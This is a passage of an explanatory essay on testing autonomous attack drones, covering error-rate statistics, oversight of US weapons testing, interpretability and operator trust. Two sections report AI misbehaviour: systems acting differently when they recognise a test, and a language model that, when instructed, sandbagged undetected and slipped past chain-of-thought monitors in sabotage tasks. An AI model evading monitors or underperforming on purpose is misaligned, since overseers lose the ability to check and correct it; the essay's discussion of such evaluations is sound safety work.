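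A single figure for "accuracy" can hide all of this. Software that labelled all 10,000 objects "something else" would be right 99% of the time without finding any tanks. A reviewer therefore needs separate figures for the detection rate and the false alarm rate, plus an estimate of how many armoured vehicles are in the area. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, the maker needs to test the software on about 3,000 different non-targets and get no false alarms. Collecting that many pictures is realistic, but 3,000 frames from one video of a car park wouldn't count, because they would mostly show the same objects.

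### A program that was confidently wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior U.S. Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recognition program that had done well under perfect conditions. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time with the second sensor's data, but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and he blamed the training data.

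The 90% was the program's own confidence, not a success rate the Air Force had measured or claimed. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test with a second sensor. Nobody seems to have used the program in combat.

For the example drone, overconfidence would be worse than low accuracy. The threshold would stop most of the wrong attacks if the classifier gave low scores to objects it couldn't recognise, but it gives no protection when wrong answers score 0.9. Testers can check for overconfidence by collecting all the objects that scored about 0.9 and counting how many really were armoured vehicles. If only one in four were, the operator should not read the score as a probability. Testers have to repeat the check for each kind of weather and viewing angle, because Simpson's program might well have passed it with the first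 sensor.

The case is old, but the same problem still occurs. Experiments by Shaya in 2026 and by Ngu and colleagues in 2025 found drops of similar size when the scenes or the weather changed.

Public figures for systems that armed forces actually use are scarcer. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, and still cited by Air Force Times in 2026, show that human analysts correctly identified 84% of objects, while Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, identified about 60%, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The data don't separate missed targets from false alarms, so they can't show how often Maven would pick the wrong thing. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in the Air Force Times article that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is his impression rather than a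 test result, but admitting it goes against his commercial interest. His company leaves the decision to strike to a human operator.

### Enemies, updates and systems that recognise a test

The rule of three treats the next flight as one more draw from the same pool as the test flights. It covers even errors nobody has thought of, provided the conditions that cause them are as common in testing as in use. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, about a UNIDIR report on data problems, gives an example of an error that a test range might never produce. An infrared sensor could mistake the heat of several radiators close together for people. If testers had seen this happen, soldiers would know to watch for it, but otherwise they'd have no reason to doubt the machine until after it had fired.

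An enemy changes the conditions on purpose. Popular Science reports that researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked a little more like an 8, and a Tesla accelerated to 85. No number of drives past ordinary signs would have revealed this. Testers can hire people to play the enemy and try to fool the drone, and should keep hiring them while it is in service. It is useful to know how long these people take to find a trick that works, but the trials don't produce an error rate, because the attackers choose the cases.

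After a software update, makers can reuse a drone's earlier test results only for parts that the update cannot affect. This is hard to establish for a classifier, since retraining it on new pictures of tanks can change its scores for tractors. Testers can at least run the same pictures through every version and look for changes. They should keep those pictures away from the people who train the classifier, or it will end up trained on them and its test scores will no longer show how well it handles new pictures.

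A more unusual problem is that a system can behave differently when it is being tested, which doesn't take much intelligence. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced the engine's pollution only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers designed that behaviour, but a system that learns could acquire something like it if its training rewarded good behaviour only in situations that looked like tests. Developers of large language models have found models writing in their working notes that a task looks like an evaluation.

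The example drone's classifier cannot recognise when it is being tested, but a drone whose missions are planned by a language model might. For such a drone, 3,000 clean trials could show only that it behaves well in trials. Testers can make trials harder to recognise by running some unannounced during routine missions, and they can compare the drone's logs from tests and ordinary missions. If it asks for permission less often on ordinary missions, for example, they should disregard its test record on that point.

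### Why testing alone can't show very low error rates

Even perfectly representative trials can't measure very low failure rates in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli show this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for software such as aircraft controls, where a failure can kill everyone on board. Engineers may require such software to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait about 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

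Testing would take too long even if programmers repaired each fault they found and extrapolated from the software's improvement. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried extrapolating with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend had continued perfectly, the programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard. Finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years, because rare faults take a long time to appear.

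Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and combine their outputs by voting. The example drone could carry two classifiers and attack only when both classified its target as an armoured vehicle. If each had a false alarm rate of 1% and their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong about one object in 10,000. But two classifiers trained on similar pictures will probably mistake the same tractor for a tank. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can prove independence by experiment at very low failure rates, since that would take as much testing as before. Two classifiers may still be better than one, but the maker can't just multiply their error rates to get the combined rate.

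Systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough to test it to the aircraft standard. The exception doesn't apply to the example drone, whose classifier receives several pictures a second.

An attack drone doesn't have to meet the aircraft standard, though. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 forty-minute flights without an error, or 2,000 hours in the air. Twenty drones that each flew five times a day could do it in a month. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take the same drones more than eight years.

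Which of these an army needs depends largely on how many drones it plans to launch. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an army that launches 50 drones a year should expect a wrong attack about once in twenty years, while one that launches 100,000 should expect 100 wrong attacks every year. A month of testing could therefore be enough to justify using the drone occasionally but far from enough to justify using it in large numbers.

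Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), from the British defence ministry's laboratory, is a little more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He shows that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that where they can, an army that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. The two positions are compatible, since even a modest reliability figure is more useful than a certificate that the makers followed the right procedure.

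### What simulation, field trials and earlier evidence add

A simulator can run a million flights in the time a test range needs for a few dozen. It can also include events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage, such as a child running up to a tank during the dive. But a million simulated flights without an error show only that the drone makes fewer than about three errors per million flights in that simulator. The simulated tractors are based on what the programmers thought tractors look like, and the drone's worst mistakes may involve something the programmers left out.

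Field trials include things that programmers leave out of simulators, like mud, real jammers and soldiers who haven't slept. There will never be many field trials, and one good way to use them is to check the simulator. Testers could make 200 real flights, recreate each one in the simulator, and compare the classifier's scores for the same objects. If the scores match in daylight but not at dusk, the simulated dusk flights shouldn't count as evidence.

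Public demonstrations are much weaker evidence than trials. Popular Science describes a video demonstration from October 2020 in which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

A reviewer usually knows something before the trials begin, such as how an earlier version performed or how the same classifier did in another drone. A simple statistical way to combine this knowledge with new results is to treat it as a number of trials already flown, counting failures as well as successes. Suppose the previous version made 2,000 clean flights. If the reviewer counts all of them, the new version needs only 1,000 to reach 3,000. If the reviewer thinks the update was large and counts half, it needs 2,000. The right fraction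 is a matter of opinion, so the reviewer should write it down, with reasons, before seeing the new results.

None of this produces a single reliability figure for the drone. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* notes that even a rifle has no single rate of jamming, because it jams more in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less when a marine clears the sand out. It also describes an error that a reliability test would count as a success. An anti-radiation missile dependably flies to the strongest radio source it can detect, even if that source is civilian. A test report is more useful to a commander if it lists error rates by terrain, weather, time of day and type of crew, and leaves blanks for conditions nobody has tested.

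### Whether robots make fewer mistakes than soldiers

A drone that makes mistakes might still be better than the soldiers it replaces. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, the best-known advocate of this view, argued in the late 2000s that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait for more evidence before firing, and it doesn't act from fear or anger. Arkin also thought that designers could spare robots from the "scenario fulfillment" that the Navy partly blamed for the shooting down of Iran Air 655. He did not claim that existing robots were good enough.

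Soldiers are known to make such mistakes. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that U.S. forces caused in Afghanistan. In Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties (17%).

One of CNA's cases is close to what Arkin had in mind. In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar Province had been attacked every day for a week. They saw people digging and moving rocks near a place from which fighters had attacked them before, and one person seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. None wore the headscarves that women there usually wear. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four others. The girls, aged 6 to 17, had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

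Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes making a similar mistake. In 2009 he was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He gave permission to fire, and his men hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped him. But he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. His experience supports Arkin on how often people err, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion about autonomous weapons.

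We can't tell from these data whether robots would do better, because CNA's percentages are shares of casualties, not false alarm rates. Calculating a false alarm rate for soldiers would require a count of all the farmers, children and friendly troops they looked at and correctly left alone, which armies don't record.

It is also hard to say which errors are human. CNA counts the Patriot shootdown of the Navy F/A-18 as a human error, although the computer had made a mistake too.

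Some errors should not count on either side of the comparison. On 28 February 2026, an American cruise missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to Air Force Times. Sources told CNN that the military had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped to choose the target, and former officials blamed people rather than AI. If the coordinates were wrong, a perfect classifier that only guided the missile to them would not have prevented the deaths.

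The human error rate can change too. After American air strikes killed at least 26 civilians at Bala Balouk in 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations. It studied what normal life in an area looked like before sending troops in, and placed snipers in advance so that units would need artillery and bombs less. Civilian casualties fell, and CNA found that the missions were apparently no less effective. CNA attributes much of the improvement to soldiers having fewer decisions to make under pressure. A fair comparison would be between robots and soldiers who have had this kind of preparation.

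CNA suggests that governments compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit people or things that nobody meant to attack. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* adds that they should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, since no drone launches or maintains itself. This seems right, and an army could begin by having crews with and without the drone search the same fields in exercises. In the one direct comparison above, the analysts scored 84% and Maven 60%, but the task was finding objects in images, which is easier at a desk than under fire.

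Even a fair comparison of averages could mislead. Suppose a district has 1,000 civilian vehicles, and human crews would wrongly attack ten of them, spread roughly evenly. The drone would wrongly attack only five, so on average it is twice as safe. But all five would be among the district's 50 tractors of one model. The owners of those tractors would face a 10% risk instead of 1%, while everyone else's risk would fall to zero. The tractor owners would have a strong complaint, and they couldn't learn of their higher risk from the average.

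These errors also last longer. A soldier who fires at a tractor will probably be more careful next time, but the drone's classifier will keep making the same mistake until someone changes it. Reviewers should therefore ask for the error rate in the worst-affected group as well as the average, and look for mistakes that no soldier would make.

Following the rules doesn't guarantee a better result either. CNA cites an early study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as conventional cars to be in a crash, though they were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but didn't anticipate other people's bad driving. Similarly, a drone could pass every test of whether it follows its instructions and still kill more bystanders than a soldier would.

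### Who checks the tests in the United States

American rules require a good deal of testing. According to the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets out procedures to ensure that the weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, can be stopped and resist manipulation by an enemy. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire if the update shortened testing.

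The Pentagon's general test policies already had gaps. A review by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that they did not fully reflect good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). GAO made 13 recommendations. Eight months later the Pentagon had acted on none of them, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

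The rules also depend on people with no stake in the results to check them. In 1983 Congress created an independent office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failing its tests. Operational tests try a weapon under realistic conditions. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts, explains that the law bars manufacturers from taking part in these tests and that reports go straight to the defence secretary and Congress.

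In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it previously had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians. By either count, the order required cutting well over half of the civilian staff.

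The number of weapons programmes that the office oversees fell too, from 265 to 173 in a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the number had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programmes left the list because they had completed testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Even so, there are now almost six programmes for each civilian position, compared with two and a half per filled position before the cuts. The load on each specialist is higher, because the positions include administrative staff.

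GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. Breaking Defense reports that the gaps in expertise include electronic warfare, which is especially relevant to drones because it covers jamming. GAO describes an increased risk that weapons will reach soldiers with undocumented faults, but doesn't identify a case where this has already happened.

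The office might never review a small attack drone. The Pentagon buys many new weapons through the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for prototypes and equipment that it wants quickly. According to the Office of Senator Warren, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

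It has also become harder for outsiders to check the office's work. On 30 July 2026 it withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine the details into profiles of American weaknesses. This is plausible, since an enemy would want a list of the conditions in which a drone fails. But independent reviewers need the same list, and they can now read the reports only with a military access card.

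## What can be learned from looking inside the system

Suppose the example drone completes 3,000 varied flights at the test range without a wrong attack. That supports an error rate below 1 in 1,000 there, but it doesn't show why the drone left the tractors alone. If every tractor at the range was green, the classifier may have learned to ignore green things, and it could attack a grey one. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results can justify using a system that may be reaching "right answers for wrong reasons".

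Reviewers can inspect the classifier to check whether it identifies targets for the wrong reasons before the drone encounters a grey tractor. They may ask how the classifier works in general, why it gave a particular tractor a score of 0.94, or how uncertain its output is. Each question needs its own methods, none of which depend on whether the drone's inner states are conscious.

### Predictability and understandability

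*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, separates two qualities that people want from military AI. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can follow the reasons for what it does. A system can have one quality without the other. For example, a soldier who has used a classifier for a year may know that it fails at dusk without knowing why, and an engineer may be able to explain a failure afterwards without having foreseen it.

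Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if it never malfunctions, the people who send it in can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. He calls this operational unpredictability, and thinks every autonomous system has some. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and even of a simple program whose every response is fixed in advance. He thinks people should ask instead whether they can predict what the system will do in a given situation.

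The example drone's rule for diving, which is to dive after enough high scores in a row, easily passes Wood's test. The classifier is harder to assess this way, because people describe situations in words such as "a grey tractor at dusk", while the classifier receives a grid of pixel values. Nobody can work out from the words what score the pixels will get.

Holland Michel's report recommended standard measures of predictability and understandability, according to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*. Six years later, Boothby still describes the measurement of opacity as work in progress.

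### How sure the classifier is

Devitt wants weapons to display their level of confidence or uncertainty to users. The example drone can only show its score, which is a good guide to the odds only if it is calibrated. In a calibrated system, about 90% of the objects scoring 0.9 are armoured vehicles, about 60% of those scoring 0.6 are, and so on.

Suppose testers test the classifier on new pictures of 500 armoured vehicles and 500 other objects. Two hundred of the pictures score about 0.9, and 180 of these show armoured vehicles, so the classifier is well calibrated at that score.

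Now suppose the army uses this well-calibrated classifier over farmland, where 100 of 10,000 objects are armoured vehicles. In the test, 36% of the armoured vehicles and 4% of the other objects scored about 0.9. At the same rates, 36 armoured vehicles and 396 other objects on the farmland would score about 0.9. Only about one in twelve objects with that score would be an armoured vehicle, although the classifier hasn't changed. The makers could correct the scores if they knew the mix of objects, but an army often searches an area because it doesn't know how many enemy vehicles are there.

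A classifier can be well calibrated and still be bad at finding targets. If 1% of the objects on a stretch of farmland are tanks, a classifier that gave every object a 0.01 probability of being a tank would be perfectly calibrated but would never find one.

Makers can reduce a system's overconfidence by shrinking all its scores by an amount chosen using a separate set of pictures. The correction may fail in conditions unlike those in the pictures, such as after a change of sensor like the one that made the Air Force's target recognition program fail.

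A single score also can't distinguish an ambiguous object from an unfamiliar one. One remedy is to train several classifiers from different random starting points and compare their scores. If all of them give an object about 0.5, it probably resembles both categories. If one gives it 0.95 and another 0.10, it is probably unlike anything in the training pictures, and the drone should not attack it. Agreement is weaker evidence that an object is familiar than disagreement is that it's unfamiliar, because the classifiers can make the same mistakes.

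### Why it chose this object

A heat map colours each part of a picture by how much it affected the classifier's score. To make one, a reviewer can cover a small square of the picture in grey, run the classifier again and note how far the score falls. The reviewer repeats this for every square, then colours in red the squares that lowered the score most when covered. Other methods use the classifier's internal numbers to calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the score, which is usually faster.

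Suppose the tractor's score drops from 0.94 to 0.40 when the reviewer covers its front loader, but barely changes when she covers the hedge behind it. This is good evidence that the score depended on the area around the loader. If the score had depended on the hedge instead, she would have found a serious fault.

But the map doesn't show what the classifier found in that area. It may have treated the loader's arm as a gun barrel or responded to a shadow. Wood describes two heat maps that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin presented of the same photograph of a dog. One marked the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky, and the other marked the evidence that it was a transverse flute. The two maps were very similar. Someone who saw only the first might well have concluded that the software was recognising huskies sensibly.

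Some heat maps depend little on what the classifier has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned numbers in trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, which left the classifiers unable to recognise anything. Some kinds of heat map changed, as they should have. Others hardly changed as the later layers became random, and looked much like a tracing of the edges in the picture. A reviewer can run the same check on her own method before relying on it.

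She should also treat each map as a guess and test it. If she suspects that the loader affects the score, she can photograph twenty tractors, each with its loader on and then off. Covering parts of a picture with grey squares is a weaker test, because the classifier never learned from pictures like that, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

### How the classifier works in general

A heat map explains only one score. A reviewer who wants to know how the classifier scores pictures in general can build a simpler imitation of it, which Marijan (2025) calls a surrogate model in *Through a Glass, Darkly*. The reviewer collects the classifier's scores for thousands of pictures and describes each object by a few simple features, such as its length and whether it has tracks. She then fits a short set of yes-or-no questions that reproduces the scores as closely as possible. The result might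 be "if it has tracks and is longer than five metres, the score is high".

The reviewer can understand these questions, but they aren't the drone's classifier. If their answers match the classifier's on 97% of objects, the other 3% could include every tractor the drone would wrongly attack. Marijan notes that such models are only approximations, and that some scholars think much of this research offers an "ersatz understanding" of the original.

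Interpretability research tries to understand the network itself. A network consists of layers of units, and each unit does a small calculation on the results of earlier ones. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues examined a network that labels everyday photographs and found a unit that responded to cars. This unit drew on earlier ones that responded to windows, car bodies and wheels, and it responded most when the windows were at the top and the wheels at the bottom. If a reviewer found a similar arrangement for tracks and turrets in the drone's classifier, she would have some reason to expect the classifier to work on a grey tractor as well as a green one.

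The network's next layer, however, spread the information about cars across several units that seemed mainly to respond to dogs. A reviewer who labelled those units "dog" without examining them further would have missed part of how the network recognised cars.

Another method, called probing, looks for particular information in many units at once. To find out whether the drone's classifier registers snow, a reviewer records its internal numbers while it processes pictures with and without snow. She trains a small second program to tell from these numbers alone whether a picture contains snow, then tests it on new pictures. If it succeeds, the numbers contain information about snow. The classifier might still not use that information, so she changes the numbers to resemble those from snowy pictures and checks whether the score for the vehicle changes.

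In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, they could read from the model's internal numbers which squares were empty and whose pieces were on the others. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal in the new position. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because it shows that the model was using the information.

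The Othello researchers knew what to look for because the board has 64 squares and the rules are public. Someone reviewing a military robot has no complete list of what its network might respond to in a field. She can probe for snow, shadows and gun barrels, but she will not find that the network depends on something she never thought to check. She also can't conclude that the rest of a network is harmless from the parts she understands.

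### Reasoning that a system writes down

Systems built on language models offer another kind of evidence, because many of them write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If an army used such a model to plan missions for the example drone, the model might write that the road is busy after eight, so the drone should search the northern fields first. A person or a second program can read this text alongside the model's actions and stop any step that looks dangerous, and a reviewer can read it after an accident.

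This text is easier to read than a network's internal numbers, and the model often depends on it, since each step it writes becomes an input to the next. But the text is an incomplete record of the model's calculations, and it can include a respectable reason for a choice that the model made on other grounds.

A newer model's chain of thought can also be less informative than an earlier model's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. Gizmodo quotes Astra's safety card as calling the change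 a "substantial decrease". Gizmodo also reports that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide things, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary text. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from reading the chain of thought, a model that writes down less of its reasoning would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model in addition to reading its reasoning.

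Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more worried about later models than about Astra itself. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can run data through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. The experts feared that other companies would copy and extend this design until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitoring.

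Astra is a general-purpose model and OpenAI's findings don't concern weapons, but they matter to anyone reviewing a drone whose mission planner is a language model. An update to the planner could weaken the monitoring even if the drone flew just as well as before, so the reviewer would have to retest the monitor after every update, for example by planting forbidden plans and counting how many it catches.

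### Whether a weapon has to be explainable

Some people think an army should not be allowed to use a weapon until these methods can explain its decisions. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) holds that the law of war requires commanders to know enough about how and why a weapon works to be responsible for it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that military leaders and operators need to understand why a system recommends or does something, but concedes that a full explanation may not be possible.

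Explanations also matter after an accident. Boothby points out that when a person makes a mistake, others can usually find out why and learn from it, but with AI they may not be able to do so in time, or at all. The roboticist Alan Winfield says in Scientific American that it would be "simply not acceptable" to tell an investigator or a judge that nobody understands why a driverless car did what it did.

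Wood thinks explanations are valuable to engineers but much less so to soldiers. If a weapon flies without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanation. If someone supervises it, a short explanation may leave out the detail that matters, and a full one takes too long to read in combat. Commanders might also assume that anyone can operate a system that provides explanations, and so train its crews less. He argues that soldiers need to know when a weapon will fail, and that they can learn this without knowing why.

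Wood adds that opacity matters little in some roles. AI pilots that have outperformed people in trial dogfights are almost certainly opaque, but he thinks targeting mistakes are much less likely in combat between fighter jets. His view is a little optimistic, because many of the known accidents involve crews or computers that misidentified friendly aircraft.

In his later paper, Wood argues that a system without explanations may deserve more trust, because its users can see that they have to judge some things for themselves. Users who catch a system giving a wrong explanation may lose more trust in it than if it had given none.

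In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people do tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive, with advice from an AI. Adding explanations to the advice didn't make people more accurate than just showing them the AI's confidence, but it did make them more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues got a more hopeful result in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them, so it learned to detect snow. They showed some of its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and ten trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the pictures had driven the answers, only three still did.

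Neither experiment involved soldiers or weapons. Ribeiro's students judged a classifier as a whole, with time to think and some training, much as a reviewer does. Bansal's participants decided whether to accept one answer at a time, which is closer to an operator's job. That difference probably matters, and the results fit Wood's view that explanations help engineers more than the people using the system.

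Wood goes too far, though, when he dismisses explanations given before launch because any list of what might affect a weapon's decisions would be either too long to use or incomplete. An incomplete list can still be useful. If reviewers find that the example drone's classifier mistakes front loaders for gun barrels, a commander can keep the drone away from farms at harvest time without knowing anything about networks.

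### What an operator and a reviewer can use

Noticing a problem and pressing "abort" would take the operator all but about two seconds of the example drone's six-second dive. That isn't enough time to interpret a heat map, and a map of a wrongly chosen tractor might convince her that the target is right. A large picture of the target would probably help her more, with a single warning when the object or the conditions are unlike anything in the tests. The warning should stop the attack unless she overrides it, so that the drone doesn't attack if she freezes. Boothby wants testers to check that a system reliably alerts its operator when it isn't working as designed, and those checks should cover this warning. Testers could fly the drone over vehicles that its makers never photographed and count how often the warning appears.

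While the drone is still searching, the operator may have half a minute, enough to compare the video with the score and a short list of known mistakes. Before launch, she has more time and can check whether the light and weather match conditions in which testers found the scores well calibrated.

Only a reviewer has time for the other methods. She can make heat maps for a thousand pictures and look for patterns, probe the network, or compare a planner's written reasoning with what the drone did. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that a lack of explainability makes it harder to diagnose failures. The reviewer needs access to the system for all of this work, and Marijan expects militaries to keep most systems too secret for outsiders to evaluate.

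After an accident, the reviewer also needs the pictures the classifier received, but the example drone destroys its own computer when it attacks. The operator's station should therefore save every frame and score while the radio link works. If jamming cuts the link, the reviewer can run an identical classifier on new pictures of the same tractor, but she can't be sure that the light, angle and score match those on the day of the accident.

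## Whether operators trust the machine as much as it deserves

Testers may find that the example drone's classifier does well at noon and badly at dusk. That finding protects the villagers only if the drone's operator trusts the classifier less as the light fades. People sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, mentions the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't step in when its automatic navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

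### Calibrated trust

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could come to harm. Reliance is the action that results from this attitude, such as approving a strike. An operator can trust a drone in this sense without believing it has good will.

An operator's trust in a drone is calibrated if it matches what the drone can do. If she overtrusts the drone, she expects more than it can deliver and is likely to misuse it. If she distrusts it, she expects less than it can deliver and may leave it in its box when it would have helped.

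An operator's trust can be right on average and still be wrong most of the time. She might trust a drone too much every evening and too little every noon. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks temporal specificity, because it doesn't follow moment-to-moment changes in what the drone can do. It lacks functional specificity if she trusts every part of the drone equally when she should trust its navigation more than its classifier. It has poor resolution if a large change in the drone's ability barely changes her trust, for example if an update cuts its wrong selections from one in five to one in fifty and she trusts it hardly more than before.

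Reliance depends on more than trust. Lee and See point out that operators may be too busy to act on their trust or distrust, or may not have enough time. If the operator of a supervised drone doesn't stop a wrong attack, she may have believed the classifier, or she may not have had time to press the abort button. Testers can tell which by showing her the same scene again without a time limit.

### Counting approvals

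The easiest way to measure operators' trust in a machine is to ask them, but their answers may not predict what they do. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people filled in a questionnaire about their complacency towards automation and then tried to catch a machine's failures. When the machine's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. An army that used this questionnaire to choose drone operators might therefore have rejected the people who were better at catching failures.

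It is more useful to show operators a mixture of correct and incorrect selections and count how often they approve each kind. Suppose, as an invented example, that the drone can't attack until its operator approves, and that it makes the 194 selections from the farmland calculation, of which 95 are armoured vehicles and 99 are not. An operator who catches 80% of the wrong selections lets about 20 through. One who catches 30% lets about 69 through. But operators who reject more wrong selections usually reject more correct ones too, so the comparison needs both numbers:

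| Operator | Correct selections approved (of 95) | Wrong selections approved (of 99) | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| Tosses a coin | 47 or 48 | 49 or 50 | 51% |
| Catches 30% of errors, rejects 5% of correct selections | 90 | 69 | 43% |
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects 20% of correct selections | 76 | 20 | 21% |
| Catches 95% of errors, rejects 60% of correct selections | 38 | 5 | 12% |

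An operator who catches 50% of errors isn't necessarily more useful than one who catches 30%. She could catch half by tossing a coin, but she would also reject half of the correct selections. Her judgement would then add nothing, and the army could get the same result by flying half as many drones.

Testers need many wrong selections to measure any of this. If an operator catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If she catches 160 out of 200, the range narrows to 74% to 85%. The testers should also count noon and dusk separately, since an operator who trusts the machine equally at both times could get a good overall score.

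The table also suggests that a human check can't make up for a bad classifier. Even the operator who catches 80% of the errors approves 20 wrong attacks. If the makers cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the drone would make only about ten wrong selections, and the operator who catches 30% would approve seven of them. A careless operator with a good classifier can therefore be safer than a careful one with a bad classifier. But the careful operator might not still catch 80% of the errors if she hardly ever saw one.

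### When the advice is worthless

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system even when evidence contradicts its output.

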